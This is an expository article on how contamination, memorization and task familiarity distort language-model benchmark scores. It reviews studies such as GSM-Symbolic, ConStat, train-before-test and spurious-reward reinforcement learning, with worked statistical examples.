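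In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names of people and things, which had little effect on average. The researchers, most of whom worked at Apple, saw these results as a sign of contamination and hypothesized that the models imitated reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

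Two later analyses dispute how much the drops show. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov reanalysed the published scores in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). With only 100 original problems, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, and most of the drops were smaller. Taken individually, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. Across groups of seven models from different families, they found weak evidence of an overall drop.

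The variants also contained larger numbers. In the toy problem, the template sets the number of bouncy balls between 85 and 200, so it cannot produce the original answer of 14. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points even if the model set up every calculation correctly. Its measured score fell by 5.9 points across all the templates. For Llama-3-8B, the estimated reduction from larger numbers was less than 1 point.

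Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the models again, which gave them the result for every question. This let them take into account that some templates are harder than others. Eight of the 20 models changed significantly when tested one at a time, and about one would do so by chance. They then measured how large the numbers in each problem were:

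γ = Σ log₁₀(n), summed over the whole numbers n in the problem

For the original toy problem, γ is 1.5 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.8, or about 5.1. For a variant with 90 blocks, 60 animals, 50 rings and 300 toys in total, it is 7.9. After Długosz and colleagues controlled for γ, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Large numbers also no longer had an effect when the models wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. For two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation the researchers found was patterns learned from the training data.

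A change that is not statistically significant may still be real, especially when there are so few original problems. The 2024 models probably did slightly worse on the variants, but the drops reflect both unfamiliar questions and harder arithmetic. Researchers have since used newly generated arithmetic problems to check gains from reinforcement learning in Qwen models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops, of up to 65%, when they added an irrelevant detail. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The statistical evidence for these drops is stronger, and Ivanova and colleagues found them significant for all 25 models.

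Newer models may not show these drops, however. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from March 2026. The original problems with irrelevant details were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. Scores again fell sharply on the full set of 945 problems, but many of the added details, such as some of a player's three-point baskets later being ruled two-pointers, could reasonably have affected the answer. On the 117 problems whose added detail GPT-5.5 judged irrelevant, scores fell by between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was significant.

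A set of 117 problems is too small to rule out a drop of a few points, but it would have revealed a drop of 30 points. Ambiguity does not explain every earlier error, because Oliver's small kiwis still count toward his total.

### Knights and knaves

Changing the numbers in a word problem does not change its logical structure. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used puzzles whose structure a program can also change. Each character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver must work out who is which.

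Suppose Ann says, "Ben is a knave," and Ben says, "We are both knaves." Ben cannot be a knight, because a knight would not call himself a knave. So Ben is a knave and his statement is false, which makes Ann a knight. If A means that Ann is a knight and B that Ben is, the puzzle is

(A ⇔ ¬B) ∧ (B ⇔ (¬A ∧ ¬B))

and its only solution is that A is true and B is false. Now change Ben's statement to "At least one of us is a knave", which replaces the last ∧ with ∨. If Ben were a knave, this would be true, and a knave cannot say anything true. So Ben is a knight, and the knave must be Ann. The change is small and the puzzle is about as hard as before, but both answers are reversed. A model that has memorized "Ann is a knight, Ben is a knave" will now get it wrong.

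Xie and colleagues combine the two results into one score:

memorization score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model also solves after the change. If a model solves only the original puzzle about Ann and Ben, its accuracy is 1, its consistency is 0 and its memorization score is 1. If it solves both versions, its score is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. If it solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 after a change, its consistency is 0.6 and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36.

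A score above zero can also come from unreliable reasoning. A model that has memorized nothing but has a 70% chance of solving any puzzle would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Comparing the score on puzzles from the training data with the score on unseen ones is therefore more informative, and the researchers also did this.

After fine-tuning on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, from two to eight characters, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all of the training puzzles of some sizes. Memorization scores were generally higher on the training puzzles than on unseen ones, and reached about 0.5 on the eight-character training puzzles. Rewording a puzzle generally reduced accuracy less than changing its logic, so a test that only paraphrases old questions can miss much of the memorization.

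But the models also got better at puzzles they had not seen, including puzzles with more or fewer characters. As training went on, they memorized more of the training puzzles and solved a larger share of the altered ones. A high memorization score shows that some of a model's correct answers are fragile, but the model may still have learned to reason about the puzzles.

### Syllogisms with unfamiliar content

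In the knights-and-knaves study, stating that knights lie and knaves tell the truth lowered the fine-tuned models' accuracy far more than any other change. They got almost every answer wrong, apparently because they relied on the usual meaning of the words instead of the definition in the puzzle.

A model can also judge ordinary syllogisms without following their logic. People tend to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias, and a model trained on human text could do the same. A test can separate logical form from familiar content by including both valid and invalid syllogisms, each with believable and unbelievable conclusions.

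| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All mammals breathe air, and all whales are mammals, so all whales breathe air. | All mammals can fly, and all whales are mammals, so all whales can fly. |
| Invalid | All roses are plants, and some plants have thorns, so some roses have thorns. | All roses are plants, and some plants are trees, so some roses are trees. |

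The two arguments in each row have the same form, so a model that judges only by form should treat them alike. A model that judges only by believability would get the arguments about air and trees right and the other two wrong. If a model gets 90% right when logic and belief agree and 60% when they conflict, the 30-point difference measures how much it relies on content. Researchers can calculate this difference without knowing what is in the model's training data.

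Replacing the terms of an argument with invented words removes almost all of its content. "All florps are dands, and some dands are miskels, so some florps are miskels" is invalid for the same reason as the argument about roses and thorns. The web has no information on whether florps are miskels, and a program can generate new words for every test. Nobody knows whether florps exist, so the test should either leave out argument forms that depend on existential import or state that florps exist.

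There are only 256 forms of syllogism, and logic textbooks list the valid ones, so a model could still have memorized the list and learned to match arguments to it. Invented words may also cause errors unrelated to logic. A tokenizer usually splits them into several pieces, which could make them harder for the model to tell apart. Testing the same arguments with single letters or unrelated real words would help check for this.

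### Dated and private tests

Researchers can also use questions written after the developer collected the training data. The AIME competition, for example, has 30 new problems every year. GPT-6 Astra's newest training data date from August 6, 2026, so the model could not have trained on problems from a later competition unless OpenAI has updated it since. Outsiders can rule out such training only if they have a reliable date for the newest data.

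Thirty problems are a small sample, though, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. One year's competition may also be harder than another's, and a new problem may closely resemble an old one.

A private test stays useful for longer because its owners do not publish the questions. ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, uses hidden tasks for its competitions. But outsiders have to trust the owners about the quality and difficulty of hidden questions. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks, but there was no official measure of human performance on the hidden competition tasks under consistent conditions.

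Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to its developer, as Zhang and colleagues had to do with GSM1k. They believed that developers do not usually train on such data, but they kept back a few extra problems in case GSM1k leaked. They also promised to publish the whole test by June 2025. Once it is public, it gives no more protection than GSM8K against contamination in later models.

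### Correcting for a difference in difficulty

Few new tests are matched to the original as carefully as GSM1k was. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) uses other models to correct for differences between the tests afterwards.

They give the old and the new test to 20 reference models and add a hypothetical model that guesses at random. They sort the scores on each test separately and pair them by rank, so that the lowest score on the new test goes with the lowest on the old one, and so on up to the highest. A smooth curve through these pairs, H, converts a score on the new test into the score to expect on the old one. For the model under study, they calculate

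δ = old score − H(new score)

Finally, they repeat the calculation many times with random samples of the reference models and questions, which shows how easily chance could have produced δ.

In one example, a model scores 60% on the new test and 72% on the old one. The reference models score much higher on the new test than on the old one, and the curve predicts that a model scoring 60% on the new test should get only 37% on the old one. The estimated gain is therefore 72 − 37 = 35 points, rather than the 12 points found by subtracting the model's two scores.

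The meaning of δ depends on the new test. If the test consists of paraphrases of the old questions, a large δ suggests that the model memorized their wording. If it consists of newly generated questions of the same type, δ also includes gains that carry over to paraphrases but not to new questions. The researchers also compared GSM8K with MathQA, a different mathematics test. A gap between two such tests is harder to interpret, because a model may have strengths that suit one test better.

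To test ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately contaminated two models in dozens of ways. ConStat detected 98% of the cases in which the resulting gain in performance did not extend to new questions, compared with 71% for the best existing detector. It also found high levels of contamination in published models, including Mistral-7B, Llama-3-70B and Yi-34B.

The result is relative to the reference models, which may be contaminated themselves. If all of them gained 5 points from exposure to the old test, the curve would include those 5 points, and another model with the same gain would have a δ of zero. This makes false accusations of contamination less likely. It also does little harm to comparisons between two models, since a gain they share does not affect the difference between them.

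### Close variants in 2026

Current models make few mistakes on simple new questions, so researchers have begun to measure how consistently the models answer them correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in families of four, each with one newly written question and three close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, have published only about 20% of the questions.

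On Google DeepMind's "Humanity's First Exam", the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a question family. The highest score measured that way was 92.4%, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

Most of the drop from about 97% to 86% could come from the stricter rule alone, so the drop is not evidence of memorization. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, it would get all four in a family right 0.97⁴ of the time, or 89%, and repeated tries would lower that further.

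The test is also a poor guide to reasoning specifically, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This selects for those models' weaknesses. Newer models from the same developers may share them, which could distort a comparison with another company's model.

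### New questions of a practised kind

New questions prevent a model from using memorized answers, but models can still differ in how familiar they are with the type of task. Suppose two models reason equally well, but one practised on thousands of school word problems during mid-training. If the practice adds 6 points to its score on both GSM8K and GSM1k, neither model shows a gap between the two tests. The practised model still scores 6 points higher than the other on each test, and a researcher who has ruled out contamination might attribute the difference to its architecture.

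A very different test of the same skill would reveal the advantage if it did not carry over, but developers may have prepared their models for that test too. The effect can be far larger than 6 points. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-character puzzles, showing it only the answers, its accuracy on unseen puzzles of that size rose from nearly zero to 52%, with no change to its architecture.

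## Giving every model the same practice before the test

Models can differ in how familiar they are with a task, even when the test questions are new. To remove this difference, researchers can train every model on the same practice questions before scoring them. This method, called train-before-test, works even when the models' training data is unknown.

Giving every model the same practice before the test shrinks the advantage of models that have already practiced, because practice has diminishing returns. Suppose practice can add at most 20 points to a score, and every 10,000 questions close half of the remaining distance to that limit. A model that has already seen 10,000 practice questions starts with a gain of 10 points, and a model that has seen none starts with no gain. After 50,000 more questions each, their gains are 19.7 and 19.4 points, so the difference has fallen from 10 points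 to 0.3, even though the first model has still seen 10,000 more questions. If every 10,000 questions added the same number of points, the difference would still be 10.

### Newer and older models

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) used the method to find out why newer models seemed to perform better than older ones for the same amount of computation. They tested 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K and MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. Developers trained these models between 2021 and mid-2024, so the scores don't describe current models.

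The researchers divided the models into those from before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to mention in their technical reports practices that could prepare a model for tests. For example, the developers of Qwen included instructions with example answers in pre-training, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 used test scores to choose their mixture of training text.

To compare models of different sizes, the researchers estimated the computation used in pre-training as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. They then fitted the equation

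A = α·max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is its pre-training computation and r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU's four-option questions. The threshold c_e is the value of log C at which accuracy starts to rise above r, and α is the slope of that rise. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computation. Suppose logarithms are to base 10, α is 0.2 and θ is 0.07. A model with ten times the threshold computation would then score 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 if it is older and 0.52 if it is newer.

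Before any extra practice, newer models scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model for each test. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. After three passes through this material, the gap was about half a point on each test and no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and many older models that had scored near chance improved by more than 10 points.

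The pattern also holds when the models are grouped by training language instead of date. Models trained on both English and Chinese text led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and practice removed most of that gap.

In a supplementary analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much of newer models' advantage remains after accounting for practice on the task. The remaining advantage was −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and 0.0 on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The MMLU result rules out all but a small advantage. The GSM8K result is compatible with newer models being anywhere from about 6 points worse to 6 points better. Both standard errors are probably too small, because the 56 models come under only 16 brand names and the usual corrections for grouped data need many more groups.

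The practice also differed slightly between models. At the standard learning rate, accuracy fell for several of the newer models, so the researchers trained those at a lower rate. To check whether this mattered, they used the best learning rate for each newer model and kept the older models' rate the same. The gap on MMLU changed only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

### Creating and removing an advantage

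If practice explains the lead of newer models, researchers should be able to produce the same lead among older models by giving practice to only some of them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues copied each of the larger older models and fine-tuned only the copies on the practice material. The copies then led the originals by slightly more than newer models had led older ones. When the researchers gave the practice to both groups, the lead almost disappeared, even though the copies had now practiced more. This is the best evidence that the method can remove an advantage whose cause is known.

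A second experiment changed the format of the questions. The standard versions of ARC Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense) do not show the model the list of possible answers. The model's choice is the answer it rates most probable as a continuation of the question. In this format, newer models had no significant lead, with gaps of 0.1 and 1.2 points. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the gaps grew to more than 11 points.

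| Models compared | Test | Gap before practice (points) | Gap after practice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Practised copies and originals | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Practised copies and originals | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older | ARC Challenge, options listed | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older | HellaSwag, options listed | 11.4 | 0.9 |

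The table gives the size of each gap but not its direction. Memorized questions probably don't explain the ARC and HellaSwag results, since both formats used the same questions. When the researchers made the reverse change to MMLU and stopped listing the options, the gap shrank to less than a point. Newer models were apparently better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not know much more. Practice material prepared for MMLU closed the gaps on ARC and HellaSwag, so practice questions need to resemble the task but don't have to come from the same test.

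There is no equivalent experiment for GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution and the gap was much larger. Newer models may have been better at mathematics itself, perhaps because they had trained on more of it.

The same study compared three model families. Pythia's corpus, the Pile, probably contained little text resembling the tests. Llama 2 trained mostly on web text, which may have contained more, and Qwen 1.5's developers had deliberately included instruction data. Before practice, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly best, and every Pythia model scored no better than chance. After practice, accuracy rose with computation in much the same way in all three families. Pythia models still scored lower than larger models trained on more text, but no lower than expected for their computation. At least on these two tests, Qwen 1.5's initial lead was not due to its design.

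### Agreement between rankings

If practice on particular tests distorts scores, it should also make model rankings differ more from test to test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, checked this with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 tests. They fine-tuned every model separately for every test, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. For each one, they tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions.

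They measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose one test ranks three models X, Y, Z and another ranks them X, Z, Y. Two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones average about 0.

Practice raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests. If there are no ties, two tests put a pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time after practice, up from 76%. For the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, τ rose from 0.55, only slightly above the average before practice, to 0.84.

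Rankings could also agree because the fine-tuning imposed its own pattern. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured the models' perplexity on text from 2025, which was newer than any of the models. For base models, perplexity before any practice predicted the rankings after practice well, with an average τ of 0.78, which is hard to explain if the fine-tuning had created the rankings. For models already fine-tuned to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51, possibly because such fine-tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

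However, agreement does not prove that a ranking is right. The largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and a model that much larger will score higher on almost any test. The researchers also left out LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, and four other tests because more than a fifth of the models, mostly small ones, did not improve on them with practice. The results are therefore weaker evidence about logic than about the knowledge and language tasks that made up most of the 24.

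### Why extra preparation stops paying

Developers could respond to train-before-test by preparing their models even more heavily. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) analysed this as a game in which each developer chooses how much effort to put into preparing for a test and is rewarded according to its rank. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer could do better by changing only its own effort.

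An ordinary leaderboard generally has no equilibrium, meaning a state in which no developer would gain by changing how much it prepares its model for the test. A developer just behind a rival gains by preparing a little more, which gives the rival a reason to respond, and a developer whose rival has given up can save money by preparing less. If the organizer first gives every model enough practice, then under certain assumptions there is exactly one equilibrium, in which no developer prepares any further and the ranking follows the models' underlying quality.

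In a case study with Qwen2.5 models, the organizer's practice took 3,000 training steps. After that, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to overtake another model. Rivals of similar quality would probably need fewer steps, perhaps far fewer, because the models in the study had between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters and so differed widely in true ability. The analysis also assumes that a single number describes a model's quality on the test.

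### Practice without a training set

Train-before-test needs suitable practice material, which many reasoning tests lack. The AIME competition has no official training set, and most of the practice questions supplied with MMLU test reading comprehension instead of knowledge. The choice of material also affects scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. A researcher could therefore make one model look better than another just by choosing practice material that suits it.

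Their alternative, published in March 2026, lets a model practise on the test's own questions with almost no answers supplied. It has two stages, both using reinforcement learning.

In the first stage, the researchers pick one question and give the grader its correct answer. The model attempts the question 32 times, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. After many repetitions, the model has learned the kind of response the test requires, such as a chain of reasoning followed by a final answer in a box.

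In the second stage, the model works through the test questions without their answers. It again makes 32 attempts at each one, and the most common final answer serves as a provisional answer key:

provisional answer = the answer a that maximizes Σ 1{answer of attempt i = a}

The expression in braces counts as 1 if attempt i ended in a, and 0 otherwise. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches the provisional answer and 0 if it doesn't. Training then compares each reward with the average for the 32 attempts. Suppose 20 attempts at the problem about Oliver's kiwis end in 190 and 12 end in 185. The average reward is 20/32, or 0.625. The attempts that ended in 190 have rewards 0.375 above the average, so training makes them more likely. The others have rewards 0.625 below it, so they become less likely. After training, the researchers score the model against the real answers.

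In this example the majority is right. If 20 attempts had given the wrong answer 185, training would have reinforced the mistake. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in majority votes. One is chance, whose effect shrinks as the number of attempts grows. The other is a model's tendency to give a wrong answer more often than the right one, which more attempts do not correct. If a question has two possible answers and each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 31 attempts is right about 87% of the time, and the majority of 101 attempts about 98% of the time. If each attempt has a 40% chance, the figures are about 13% and 2%.

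Training each model on its own majority-vote answers weakens the claim that every model gets the same practice. All the models see the same questions, but a model that is usually right learns from mostly correct answers, while a weaker one may learn from its own mistakes. Majority voting could therefore widen the gap in ability between models as well as making them equally familiar with the test.

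The single labelled example matters more on some tests than on others. For a medical diagnosis test, Wang and Heckel used one labelled case for each of four diseases. When they skipped the first stage, a small Qwen model answered "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. If a model nearly always gives the same answer, majority voting always rewards that answer. On MATH-500, majority voting worked without the first stage, though less well than with it.

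The results were more stable than with ordinary fine-tuning. Changing the labelled example altered accuracy on MATH-500 by less than 1 point. The method also raised the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA from 0.58 to 0.91. It took 6.6 times the computing time of a direct test of a small model on GSM8K, compared with 32 times for ordinary fine-tuning. It does not suit programming tasks, because two correct programs can look completely different, which makes it hard to count them as the same answer in a vote.

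### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

Wang and Heckel used the method to ask how much fine-tuning improves reasoning. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned, mostly by reinforcement learning. In published scores, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After every model had practised, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model overtook several of the fine-tuned versions. The average gap was also small for the 1.5-billion-parameter models and on other competition problems.

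Part of the 27 points may come from differences in measurement. Wang and Heckel compared scores from their own set-up with figures published in other papers, which may have used different prompts and limits. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that putting questions in Qwen's official chat format sharply lowered the base model's accuracy on MATH-500, and that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to its score without that format. This supports the view that the base model was more unfamiliar with the task than unable to do it. It also means a better prompt might have closed some of the gap without any training.

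Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead after practice. Distillation trains a model to imitate answers written by a stronger one, in this case DeepSeek-R1, which is known for long chains of reasoning. Wang and Heckel conclude that distillation can improve reasoning in a way that practice on the task does not reproduce. Their tests cut answers off at about 3,000 tokens, which may have understated the lead, because such a limit probably lowers scores most for models that imitate long reasoning.

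### Could practice bring out memorized answers?

There is good evidence that Qwen2.5 models saw MATH-500 problems in pre-training, which suggests another explanation for the vanishing gap. If the base model has memorized some of the answers, practice may just make it better at recalling them. Its fine-tuned versions would have memorized the same answers, since they all started from the same base. The gap on MATH-500 could then close without showing anything about reasoning. A finding by Wu and colleagues makes this explanation more plausible. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching a wrong majority answer still raised its accuracy on MATH-500, but the same training did not help a Llama model.

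Wang and Heckel tested for overfitting by letting models practise on 250 of the MATH-500 problems and scoring them on the other 250. Accuracy was almost the same on both halves, which shows that the models did not just fit the questions they practised on. But this does little to answer the objection about memory, because the other 250 problems have been public for just as long, and practising on the first half could have made a model better at recalling answers to the second.

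AIME 2025 is more informative, because the competition took place after the release of Qwen2.5-Math. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it completed 55% of the MATH-500 problems word for word, but none from AIME 2025. After practice, the average gap between the base model and its fine-tuned versions was nevertheless small on AIME 2025, and stored answers are unlikely to explain that. But the test has only 30 problems, so a real gap of several points could easily go unnoticed.

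The third piece of evidence comes from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and Oat-Zero, a version of it fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. The scores before practice again come from published work. OlympiadBench is a set of harder competition problems.

| Test | Model | Before practice (%) | After practice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Base | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| MATH-500 | Oat-Zero | 50.0 | 46.3 |
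| OlympiadBench | Base | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| OlympiadBench | Oat-Zero | 14.7 | 12.5 |

A score of 0.6% clearly understated what the base model could do. Its gap to Oat-Zero on MATH-500 fell from 49 points to 6. Llama models show much less sign of having memorized MATH-500, so this result is harder to attribute to memory. Memory may still have contributed, because this base model had received extra training on mathematics questions, some of which may have resembled the test. The remaining gaps are not trivial either, and on OlympiadBench Oat-Zero still solved about 30% more problems than the base model.

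The evidence favours task familiarity as the main reason the gap vanishes, though memorisation probably also raised Qwen's scores on MATH-500. A study could measure how much by reporting each model's gain separately for old and new problems, with several hundred of each.

### Objections to equal practice

The most practical objection is that train-before-test requires permission to train the model. Open-weight models allow this, but Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial developers do not make fine-tuning easy. They argue that the fault lies with those developers. They may be right, but that does not help a researcher who wants to compare a closed model with an open one. Even with open weights, fine-tuning can take far more computing than testing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors to fine-tune their models, compared with about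 400 hours to test them.

Suitable practice material may also be unavailable. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) acknowledged in the first version of *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that it would be difficult to correct for training on task data that a developer keeps private. If a company has paid experts to write thousands of excellent logic problems, public practice questions may never bring another model to the same level.

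A score after practice measures a model's potential, or how well it can do once trained for the task. LM-Harmony's *train-before-test* leaderboard ranks models this way for people who plan to fine-tune one on their own data. The ordinary score is more useful to someone who will use a model as released. For this user, a model that fails at logic puzzles because it misunderstands the questions has a real weakness, even if a few hours of training would fix it.

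Practice can also erase a real advantage, which is a more serious problem for comparing architectures. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model are trained on the same text, but only the mixture-of-experts model learns a general method for solving word problems from it. Practice on hundreds of thousands of worked solutions could then teach the dense model the same method. The two would score alike, and a researcher might conclude that the architecture made no difference, even though the mixture-of-experts model had learned much more from ordinary text.

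How far this applies depends on how much the practice teaches. The 600,000 problems used for GSM8K amount to a long course in school mathematics, so the 19-point gap may have disappeared partly because the models learned mathematics, as well as because they became familiar with the task. This objection applies less to majority-vote training, which provides only one correct answer from outside and leaves the model to supply the rest. The distilled models also still led after the practice, so practice does not erase every difference.

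Equal practice can also introduce new differences between models. A model that learns quickly from a few thousand examples gains more from the same practice, and one fine-tuning recipe may suit some designs better than others. The learning rate that damaged several of the newer models is an example. All the models in the two main studies were dense transformers, so neither study shows how the method performs when architectures differ.

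Practice on a task also doesn't equalize everything else in the training data. In the earlier example with invented numbers, mixture-of-experts models led dense ones by 14 points, of which 2 came from the architecture and 12 from the training text. Suppose 8 of those 12 points came from familiarity with the task and 4 from a broader grounding in mathematics that practice doesn't supply. Train-before-test would reduce the gap from 14 points to 6, which is much closer to the architecture's real effect of 2 points but still three times as large.

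## Separating the effect of fine-tuning from what the base model already had

Base models nearly caught up with their own fine-tuned versions after equal practice, which raises the question of how much fine-tuning adds. Researchers usually measure this with a matched pair, subtracting the base model's score from that of its fine-tuned version. The two models share an architecture and a pre-training corpus, so neither of these can explain the difference in scores, even if the corpus is secret.

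But the size of the gain can still depend on the corpus. Let F be 1 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the base model, and let D again be the percentage of reasoning text in the pre-training corpus:

S = a + c·D + f·F + g·D·F

Subtracting the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's leaves

gain = f + g·D

The direct effect of the corpus, c·D, cancels, but g·D does not. If f is 3 and g is 4, the same fine-tuning adds 7 points to a model with 1% reasoning text and 23 points to a model with 5%. A researcher who tried the method only on the second model would measure its gain correctly but would be wrong to expect the same gain in other models.

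Real gains can differ by even more than this. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to several checkpoints of AI2's OLMo-2-7B (copies of the model saved during training). Two of the checkpoints had each solved 3.5% of a set of computer-generated arithmetic word problems. After reinforcement learning, the best run from one solved 8.5%, and the best run from the other solved 55%. The two checkpoints differed only in how much training they had received before the reinforcement learning.

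### Random rewards and the Qwen models

Reinforcement learning is supposed to work because the grader rewards correct answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the grader with worse ones and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500. The first version of Shao and colleagues' paper gives these gains:

| What the grader rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
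|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Correct answers, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Attempts chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they improved a Qwen model almost three-quarters as much as correct rewards did. They often did nothing for Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models. Many papers had tested new training methods mainly on Qwen models, so the results of some of those methods may be due to the base model.

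Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping in GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO compares each reward with the average for a group of attempts. If rewards are random, right and wrong attempts are equally likely to score above average, so the changes should cancel over time. But clipping limits how far an update can move a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Under random rewards, the net effect of clipping is to push a probability back when it leaves this range.

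Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect of clipping with two tokens. One starts with a probability of 0.5, so its limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping can push it in either direction. The other starts at 0.85, which makes its upper limit 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping never pushes this token down and its probability tends to rise. Random rewards therefore make a model do more of what it already usually does. Qwen2.5-Math often wrote Python code in its reasoning without running it, and the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%. Strengthening a habit like this raises the score if it tends to go with correct answers.

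*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. Its experiments suggest that clipping mainly makes a model more certain of its outputs, but not necessarily more accurate. The paper instead proposes that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right, because it produces fewer wrong attempts that could be rewarded. Its training problems came from datasets that are not among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, though such a list may not cover everything in a web-scale corpus.

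### Questions cut short

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's gains came from leaked test questions, so they asked models to complete shortened ones. One prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", the exact wording in MATH-500, and then correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B generated a different question about divisors.

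The table shows how often each model completed a question word for word from its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

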